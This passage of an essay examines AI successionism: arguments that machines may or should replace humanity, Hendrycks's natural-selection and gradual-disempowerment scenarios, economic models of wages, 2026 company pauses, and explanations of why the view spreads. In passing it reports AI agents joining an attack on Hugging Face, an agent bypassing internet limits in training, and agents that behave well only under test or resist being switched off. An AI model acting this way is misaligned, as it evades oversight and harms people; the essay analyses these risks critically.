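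A second objection is that the values of machine successors could move much further from ours than those of human descendants. Every human generation has had a human brain, with much the same fears and attachments. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe the minds of biological creatures as a small part of a much larger space of possible minds. One of Hanson's readers gave him the example of a Stone Age hunter who saw the modern world. The hunter would be bewildered, but would recognise families, love and beauty. If all future minds descended instead from a machine that wanted only to clean houses, the hunter would see empty, spotless houses.

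Hanson replied that the range of values human minds can reach is terrifying enough already. History does show that having a human mind doesn't guarantee decent values, but it doesn't show that decent values would be as common in minds that aren't human. His hope also relies on competition, which would preserve the things people care about only where they helped a mind to compete.

Hanson does not expect the new minds to kill off the old. He points out that farmers did not exterminate all foragers and industrial societies have not exterminated farmers. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, made a broader claim in his reply to Sutton in Toronto, saying that history contains "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed. That may be close to true of deliberate extermination, but many large animals died out after people arrived on their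 continents, and most biologists think hunting was at least part of the cause. Foragers also survived mainly where farmers could not reach or did not want the land.

### The charge of speciesism

Some successionists think that preferring human beings is simply a prejudice. In the best-known story, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay that draws on Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In that account, Page argued passionately that digital life was the desirable next step in "cosmic evolution" and that it would be wrong to hold digital minds back.

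Vox dates the accusation to 2015, and the essay dates the conversation to 2017, the year Tegmark's book came out. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk puts it in 2013. The accounts come from Musk and other guests, so they are good evidence that the two men quarrelled but weaker evidence of Page's exact words.

Minsky had made a similar accusation at least twenty years earlier. *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (Horgan, 2026) recounts a conversation at MIT in May 1993 in which Minsky said that people would soon build machines that surpassed them as scientists. When Horgan objected that this would be machine science, not human science, Minsky replied, "You're a racist, in other words." Horgan saw no sign of irony, though a former associate had warned him not to use Minsky's outrageous remarks unless Minsky said them three times. Minsky was defending the machines' work, however,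 and Horgan had said nothing about whether people should survive.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. They used it to mean giving less weight to a creature's interests merely because it belongs to another species. On this view, if a machine can suffer, its suffering matters as much as anyone's, even if it is made of silicon. Many people who fear AI agree. Bostrom thinks a sufficiently detailed brain emulation would be conscious. Yudkowsky objects to what a paperclip maximiser would do, whatever it is made of.

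But we can give others' interests equal weight without being obliged to make way for them. A tenant who refuses to move out to make room for an equally deserving family is not a bigot. In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that if a human took their side, the right question would be which side that person was on. Vox similarly argues that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

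A successionist can answer that any privileged group, including slave owners, could say the same. This answer is partly right. Loyalty to their own kind can justify people in defending their lives and their share of the future, but it would not justify permanent rule over machines that had lives of their own.

### More minds, or better ones

In comments for the Wall Street Journal essay, Sutton said that there was nothing sacred about human DNA. He said that if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their disappearance would be OK. That judgement is easiest to defend on what philosophers call the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of the good in all lives.

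Suppose that the world could hold either 8 billion people or 80 billion machine minds, with lives equally worth living. Counting one unit per life, the machines win by 80 billion to 8 billion. Doubts about whether the machines feel anything may not change the result. If there is only a 20 percent chance that they do, the expected total is still

0.2 × 80 billion = 16 billion,

twice the human figure. With enough machines, the chance could be tiny and the total view would still favour them.

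Critics of the total view say that it treats people as containers for something valuable, to be replaced when better containers are available. In this example, 8 billion people lose everything. The machines gain their lives, but if nobody had built them, no machine would have existed to miss out. These critics hold that living people have a claim not to be replaced, which a larger total elsewhere cannot cancel.

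The best successionist reply is that nobody has to die early. People could gradually have fewer children while the machines multiplied, and the last humans could live out long, comfortable lives. If everyone did this freely, the succession would violate no living person's claim. Some people would still lose something they care about, since they want grandchildren and expect others to carry on their work. But most forecasters don't predict this kind of succession. In Moravec's forecast, for example, the machines arrive from the asteroid belt while people are still using the planet.

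In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his podcast series about a "worthy successor", Daniel Faggella asks how we should define and create one. He means an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly prefer it to run the future. His main conditions are that it should be conscious and that it should keep developing new abilities and new forms of value. In talks, according to Vox, he compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, though perhaps not the best one. Someone who believes that might makes right could welcome any successor, but Faggella could not, because a powerful machine without conscious experience would fail his test.

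His first condition answers the most serious objection to succession, which is that the machines might not be conscious. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society of economic and technological marvels with no one to benefit from them, and called it a Disneyland without children. It resembles George Eliot's silent machines, but with a modern economy. The total good in such a world would be zero, however many machines it contained.

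Successionists usually reply that experience depends on how a system works, and that silicon could perform the same functions as neurons. Many philosophers accept this. Even on this view, a capable machine might not have experiences, because two systems can do the same job in different ways. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took 14 features from scientific theories of consciousness and looked for them in existing AI systems. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. They assumed that one of those theories is at least roughly right, but scientists have not agreed on which. So nobody can yet tell whether a machine meets Faggella's first condition, and nobody would be left to notice a wrong guess if machines without experiences replaced humanity.

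### What each machine would inherit

An em has the strongest claim to be an heir. It would start with one person's memories, affections and sense of humour, and if it works as the brain did, there is good reason to think it feels as the person did. The claim weakens as the em changes. Minsky told Horgan that he would love to know how the cellist Yo-Yo Ma felt while playing, but admitted that he would need all of Ma's memories to find out, and that in becoming Ma he would stop being Minsky. Moravec's memory-swapping uploads would have the same problem.

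A hand-written robot would inherit only what its designers chose to write down, so it would be the heir of a committee.

A trained network learns patterns from the writing of millions of people. At the New York symposium described in Vox, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be all right if humans did not survive, because AIs have trained on human text and so the human spirit would live on. This is a new argument for calling machines our heirs, and researchers can partly test it by checking how human these networks are.

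The most ambitious test so far is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in July 2025. They turned 160 psychology experiments, including gambling games, memory tests and puzzles, into plain text. More than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices in these experiments. The team then further trained Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, to predict each choice from the instructions and what the participant had done so far.

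They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. The score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person really made, so a lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44. Models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Converting these scores back into typical probabilities gives

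Centaur: e^−0.44 ≈ 64 percent

psychologists' models: e^−0.56 ≈ 57 percent

Llama alone: e^−0.58 ≈ 56 percent.

Centaur also did well when the team changed a task's story, for instance by replacing spaceships with flying carpets. Llama's own score may be the most interesting result for the question of inheritance, because Llama had learned mainly from text and predicted people's choices almost as well as the specialists' models did.

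Critics doubt that Centaur works like a mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. In another test, it gave a reaction time of one millisecond, too fast for any human nervous system. Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always pick the option labelled J. Centaur still chose much as people had under the original instructions. It had apparently learned to continue the pattern of answers while making little use of the instructions.

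The original result still matters despite these failures, since predicting 60,000 people's choices is useful even if the method is very unlike human thinking. But the failures show that a close match on one set of tests can hide large differences elsewhere.

Even a perfect score would not make Centaur share anyone's values. If one participant has turned down three risky bets and another has accepted three, Centaur will predict that the first turns down the next bet and the second accepts it. But it has no money to lose and no preference between their habits. Similarly, many of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face despite knowing it was wrong. Experience is a separate question from values. A network that has read thousands of descriptions of toothache can describe one convincingly whether or not it feels anything.

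Machines also inherit more from some cultures than from others. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models with survey answers from people in 65 countries. The models' answers were most like those of Americans and Western Europeans, and the resemblance fell steadily with a country's cultural distance from the United States. If text is what carries the human spirit forward, machines would inherit very little from people who have written little on the internet.

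### How many people hold this view

The symposium took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Vox's reporter met staff there from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that advise the US government. One speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella, the organiser, told him that he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that Faggella thinks few people outside the room share the majority's view. Some of the guests wanted to enhance humanity rather than replace it.

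Vox calls the view highly influential and points to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen has praised e/acc thinkers, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, has put "e/acc" in his social media profile. But someone can like e/acc because it opposes regulation without wanting machines to replace people, so these endorsements don't show how many technologists are successionists.

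Other reporters describe a small group with important jobs. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, David A. Price, who wrote the Wall Street Journal essay, was used to two camps, optimists and doomers, until he met a third that asked what the big deal was. Price called this third position niche, and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, told him that the few people who hold it "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". The journalist Jasmine Sun, who studies Silicon Valley's AI circles, once heard a man worry that "the monkeys", meaning humans, might still be in charge after superintelligence arrives. In an interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi introduces, Sun says she doesn't think this belief is common inside the AI companies. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) opens with a Silicon Valley dinner where, in one guest's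 paraphrase, the host congratulated his guests on being the last generation that needs to think about having children biologically.

Parties and invitation-only conferences are poor places to judge how common an opinion is, because people go to them partly to say daring things. Surveys have mostly asked about other things. Decrypt's *Transformed, Not Terminated* reports on a large survey in which few AI researchers were worried about extinction and many about jobs. The finding does not distinguish researchers who are unworried because they think extinction is unlikely from the much smaller number who may be unworried because they find it acceptable.

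The public appears to be far from successionism. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, published a poll of 2,000 American adults. About 64 percent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, or at least not until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation, and some of those may have expected humans to keep control of the machines.

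## Whether succession is inevitable, and why people come to believe it

Sutton tells people to welcome succession partly because he thinks they cannot prevent it. Two of the most detailed recent arguments that machines could take control come from people who want to prevent it. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour ruthless machines over considerate ones. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their economies and governments without any machine trying to seize it. Put together, their reasoning runs as follows:

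1. Machines become better and cheaper than people at more and more work, including making decisions.
2. Companies and governments that hand decisions to machines do better than rivals that keep people in charge.
3. Anyone who refuses falls behind, so no company or country can stop the process alone.
4. People eventually hand over so much that they can no longer take it back.

Turing never explained why cleverer machines would end up in charge. In Hendrycks's account, people put them there. He imagines a company whose AI writes advertisements from detailed instructions. After the AI goes a year without mistakes, the managers stop checking its work and just ask for a new campaign. Later they give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Each decision saves money, and a competitor that still checks every advertisement is slower and more expensive.

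### Selection among machines

Hendrycks also argues that natural selection will influence which machines receive this power. He says AI agents will meet the conditions for it, because companies will adapt them to different jobs, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever sells. The machines don't need to have offspring, a requirement that troubled Butler, because engineers who train a new model from scratch still reuse the designs and data that worked last time.

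Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and can sometimes also profit by breaking the law. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends this. An agent that is hard for its owner to switch off would also tend to spread.

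A small advantage is enough. Say that 1 agent in 100 is of the law-breaking kind, and that in each round of purchases its numbers grow 10 percent faster than those of the law-abiding kind. After 50 rounds the ratio of law-breakers to law-abiders is

(1 ÷ 99) × 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 1.19,

so law-breakers make up 54 percent of all agents. After 100 rounds they make up 99 percent. But if inspectors find and withdraw one law-breaking agent in ten each round, its relative growth becomes 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the law-breakers slowly die out. These figures are invented. They show that selection can be powerful and still run in whichever direction the rules make profitable.

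Hendrycks would reply that inspectors won't catch what agents manage to hide. He cites Volkswagen, which installed software that recognised emissions tests and made engines run cleanly only during them. An agent that could recognise a test might also behave well only while it lasted.

He thinks his forecast holds whatever kind of machine engineers build, much as people could predict eclipses before they understood gravity. That would make it an exception among predictions of succession. Yet some of his best evidence comes from a change in the kind of machine. Developers moved from programs such as the chess player Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to trained networks that nobody can read in that way, and they accepted the loss because networks performed better. This is a fair example of competition weakening control, but a limited one, because nobody had a readable program as capable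 as ChatGPT to reject.

Hendrycks wants companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to "extinguish competitive pressures", which would make no sense if succession were certain. He is alarmed that some technologists treat whatever evolution produces as progress, and points out that evolution would be bad for the machines too, since it could lock them into endless arms races with one another. He argues that even someone who cared only about filling the galaxies with digital minds would lose very little by going slowly, compared with the risk of ruining everything by rushing.

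### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but these institutions also need people. Even a dictatorship has reasons to keep its people alive, schooled and reasonably content if it depends on them as taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers. About 60 percent of American output goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, so the economy consists mainly of people making things for other people.

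Kulveit and colleagues think humans could gradually lose influence to AI even if every AI did what its maker intended. They call this gradual disempowerment. If machines did the work, most income would no longer go to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have much less reason to represent its citizens, and it could use AI to watch and persuade them. Rich AI companies could lobby for laws that made them richer. In culture, an ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out along with them, but machines could keep spreading it.

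Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will stop depending on people, which is a different problem from the human dependence on machines that Butler feared. It is in some ways worse, because people whom institutions don't need have nothing to bargain with.

In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but decide less and less. They compare this to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce remarkable art today but have little influence on the states around them. In the more severe outcome, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until some people can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues warn that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they suggest ways to slow it.

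Oil-rich states provide a rough test of this argument, because a government with enough oil money needs its citizens' taxes less. Several of these states are harsh dictatorships, as the argument implies. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and still is one, so existing institutions can evidently outlast some of the need that helped create them. However, Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and drill its wells, so we can't infer from it what would happen in a country where machines do everything.

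### Two tasks and a cheap machine

Many economists would object that comparative advantage, the principle Simon relied on, will always leave people something to sell, even if machines are better at everything. This is correct, but comparative advantage does not guarantee any particular wage.

Suppose that there are two tasks, writing reports and packing parcels. A report sells for $10 and a packed parcel earns $5.

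| | Reports an hour | Parcels an hour | Value an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 4 | $10 or $20 |
| Machine | 20 | 8 | $200 or $40 |

The machine is twenty times as good as a person at writing reports and twice as good at packing parcels. While there are only a few machines, their owners keep them all writing reports, because a machine earns $200 an hour that way and would earn only $40 packing parcels. People pack the parcels instead and can earn up to $20 an hour. That wage may rise if the machines make the country richer and it orders more parcels.

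Now suppose that anyone can get another machine for $6 an hour, the cost of the chips and electricity. Owners no longer have to choose between reports and parcels, because they can simply get more machines. A machine packs a parcel for $6 ÷ 8 = 75 cents, and competition drives the price down to that. A person who packs four parcels an hour can now earn at most

$6 × (4 ÷ 8) = $3 an hour.

Writing reports would pay only $6 × (1 ÷ 20) = 30 cents, so the person's comparative advantage is still in packing parcels, but that pays $3. If the machine's cost halves every two years, the wage falls to about 9 cents in ten years. Parcels and reports also get cheaper, but rent may not.

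The same rule explains why the wage was safe at first. When machines were scarce, an hour of machine time was worth $200, so the cap on the parcel packer's pay was $100, far above the $20 the work was worth. The cap starts to lower pay only when a machine costs less than $40 an hour. People's wages could therefore rise for years as machines improved, then collapse even though no new kind of machine had appeared.

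In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson worked this out for a whole economy. His model has a continuous range of jobs, and each job done well makes the others more valuable. Computers begin with the jobs where their advantage is greatest and take over more as they get cheaper. Wages rise while computers do only a few jobs. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. Under cautious assumptions, including that computer prices halve every two years, the economy goes from doubling every 16 years to doubling every 18 months. In one of his examples, computers go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

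Hanson allowed for two ways that human incomes could keep rising. People might insist on getting some services from other humans. If such jobs kept even a small, steady share of total output, wages would rise with the economy. People might also own the machines. If they kept a fixed share of all capital, their incomes could rise rapidly while their wages fell to almost nothing. Caplan disputed much of Hanson's em scenario, but in *What the Future Holds* he agrees that humans will probably go on living well above subsistence.

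Whether wages fall also depends on how closely a machine can replace a person. In the parcel example, the customer can't tell whether a person or a machine packed the box. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* considers an economy that could run without workers, but where workers still add something that extra machines don't quite replace. Wages in that economy keep rising as machines multiply, even though workers receive a shrinking share of total income. So full automation does not by itself make people poor. Much depends on how many buyers care whether a person did the work, and nobody can measure that for jobs that machines can't do yet.

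We can't infer from any of this who would be in control. Someone who lives on dividends needs courts that protect shareholders, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments would have less and less reason to provide such courts. A high income would not prevent succession, although rich people are better placed to resist it than poor people.

### Who does the selecting

One objection to Hendrycks is that people decide which machines to build and buy, so they can select for docile ones, as farmers do with cattle. Hendrycks anticipated this, and answers that people who select under competition have little real choice. A manager who picks the safer, slower agent loses business to one who doesn't. He even claims that almost all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection.

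Counting every choice made under competition as natural selection stretches the term too far, because it would then include the design of aircraft, which competition has not made dangerous. Hendrycks himself mentions that deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 percent in twenty years, under a regulator that has to approve each new design. Airlines compete fiercely, but none can gain an advantage by skipping the inspection.

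Buyers' choices should also favour machines that are loyal to their owners but selfish towards everyone else, at least where owners can see what their machines are doing. A company has no use for an agent that steals from it, but may be happy with one that cheats its rivals or pollutes somebody else's river. This could concentrate power in very few human hands, which would be bad, but it would not be succession. Hendrycks's argument also requires owners to lose the ability to notice or object to what their machines do. That might happen if agents hide their behaviour, or if owners come to rely on machines they no longer understand.

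Hendrycks also says his argument would be weaker if machines changed slowly from one generation to the next, if there were few different agents, or if there were little competition. Governments and companies can influence each of these conditions.

### The pauses of 2026

Recent events test the claim that nobody can stop alone more directly than they test the others. The claim is hard to make precise because what a company should do depends on what it expects its rivals to do. In a simple example, two companies can each race or pause. Each scores 1 if both race and 3 if both pause. A company that pauses while the other races scores 0.

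The outcome then depends on the score for racing while the other company pauses. If it is 4, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and score 1, and only an enforceable agreement would help them. If it is 2, perhaps because the winner gets a machine it can't control, each company prefers to pause as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so reliable inspections might be enough. People who call the race unstoppable usually assume the score is 4, though many who fear extinction ought to believe it is 2.

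In February 2026 Anthropic behaved much as the inevitability argument predicts. It had promised to stop developing its models if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company's new policy dropped that promise, and that it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

Over the summer, companies did stop some of their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic immediately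 committed to the evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and promised to match that commitment.

Later that month an OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI announced a much broader pause in training, covering its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a new model's public release, which had been planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

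OpenAI's decision therefore shows that a company can stop work without waiting for its competitors, even at some disadvantage to itself. But its rivals kept going. Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay appeared, and Google announced one on 30 September. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he had delayed one of Meta's own models over safety. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House at the end of September is voluntary. The companies' pauses lasted weeks or have only just begun, and each followed an embarrassing failure, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone would stop for years when nothing had visibly gone wrong.

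Cooperation between countries would matter most, because a company that obeys its own government's limits still has foreign rivals. In June 2026 Robert Wright called treating AI as a race with China a "suicidal ideology" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI*). He was criticising Amodei in particular, though he thought him sincere. He asked why Anthropic had no plan for coordination when Amodei had been predicting for years that AI systems would begin improving themselves. Wright saw some hope in renewed talks between the United States and China, and in the Trump administration's change of mind about reviewing powerful models. The two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but President Trump has also promised never to "stifle" AI.

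Countries have limited dangerous technologies before, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those agreements did not eliminate the weapons, and some signatories cheated, but they are good evidence that limits are possible. They are weaker evidence against the claim that limits on AI would be unusually hard to keep, since an AI model is also an ordinary commercial product that people want to buy.

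### Sceptics about the machines

The inevitability argument also assumes that machines will keep improving until they can do nearly everything people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes this a central criticism of gradual disempowerment scenarios, in which AI progresses without interruption while human influence declines.

LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, companies could reach the limits of these models well before machines are good enough to run governments. But he is working on other designs and does not think human-level machines are impossible. His doubt is a reason to expect succession later, and perhaps from a different kind of machine, but it does not remove the pressure to hand decisions to whatever machine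 eventually works.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI and went on to found several companies, rejects the whole idea more bluntly. In Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he says the public fears that machines will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and rise up to wipe out humanity, which he calls "complete and absolute nonsense". He may be right about that story, but Hendrycks and Kulveit et al. don't tell it. In their accounts, the machines need no consciousness or grievance, and people give up control for reasons that seem sensible at the time.

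### Why people believe it

Some scholars have asked why the idea of succession appeals to people, whether or not it is true. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he found people who feel trapped in a flawed world and a mortal body, and who expect a new world to arrive soon in which they will live in perfect bodies. In Moravec's version the perfect body is a computer. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, also reads Moravec and Kurzweil as promising a kind of paradise, and a Vox podcast traces today's successionism to religious ideas of salvation and transcendence.

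The forecast does resemble a promise of salvation, but the hope of eternal life doesn't easily explain why Moravec makes it. He has lost interest in uploading his mind, yet he still expects machines to replace us.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a political explanation in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the very distant future is a moral priority. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They argue that the same dream of a superior being drives companies to build general-purpose AI, and that companies should instead build modest systems for well-defined purposes.

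This explains quite well why so many founders and funders of AI companies share a vocabulary and a social circle. But it is too broad to explain successionism, because the bundle includes Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, as well as people who are eager for it. Companies also have a reason to build general-purpose AI regardless of philosophy, because customers pay for it.

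*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that discomfort about AI helps certain ideas about succession to spread, whether or not they are true. People who build AI and have heard the arguments about its dangers have to reconcile the thought that their work may be disastrous with the belief that they are good people. It is also sad to imagine machines surpassing everything that people are proud of, and few people want to be on the losing side of history. Builders who believe succession is glorious can see themselves as heroes, and those who believe it is inevitable can at least feel that they are not to blame. Kulveit quotes an essay in which Matthew Barnett and two co-authors write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence".

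Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous" and says he wrote his essay to make readers suspicious of any answer that flatters them. He offers no survey or experiment showing that builders who feel more discomfort are more likely to become successionists, so his explanation remains a plausible guess.

A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* pointed out that people could tell a similar story about those who fear AI. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that they enjoy feeling that they hold a momentous secret. Kulveit granted that belief in AI risk is a somewhat strange case too, but he defended his focus on successionism by saying that almost no philosophers endorse it and that its usual arguments contain plain mistakes. That defence is reasonable, but it relies on examining the arguments, which his essay had mostly set aside.

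The longer history of doom forecasts also makes them look suspicious. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* describes a century of popular predictions that technology was about to destroy civilisation through bombing, nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation or a hotter climate. It finds almost no such fear among the general public in the 1860s, when trains and factories were transforming city life. Intellectuals worried that the coal would run out, but hardly anyone else did. Butler's 1863 letter fits this picture, since it was one clever man's speculation and started no movement. The first popular fear of this kind followed the First World War, which had shown millions of people what machines could do to them.

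These failed predictions are a reason for caution about the next one, but they can't settle whether it is right. Palladium itself says that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning. The list is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction that everyone will die. And fearing a disaster that never came was not always foolish, because some of the fears were useful. Dread of another war, for example, helped produce the Washington Naval Treaty, in which the major powers limited their warships.

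### Why a belief's origin does not refute it

Suppose a man who sells fire alarms tells a householder that the wiring is dangerous. He has a motive to say so and would probably have said the same about good wiring, so his word is very weak evidence. But the wiring may still be dangerous, and the householder can find out by calling an electrician.

A little arithmetic makes the point exact. Suppose that a certain engineer has a 60 percent chance of coming to believe in inevitable succession if it really is inevitable, and the same 60 percent chance if it isn't, because the belief relieves her guilt either way. Someone who thought the chance of succession was 20 percent before meeting her should still think so after learning what she believes:

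(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.2.

Her belief is not evidence for or against succession. It would be evidence against succession only if she were more likely to believe in it when it was false than when it was true.

Explanations like Geraci's and Kulveit's can therefore lower the weight of a person's opinion, and they are a good reason not to be swayed by how many clever people in Silicon Valley expect machines to take over. But they don't weaken the claims about wages, competition and what governments need from their citizens, because anyone can check those without knowing who first made them.

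Unlike a belief about wiring, the belief that succession is inevitable can help make itself true. In the example of the two companies, each would rather pause if it trusted the other to pause, but a company convinced that its rival will race anyway has a strong reason to race too. Stopping therefore becomes harder as more companies come to believe that nobody can stop.
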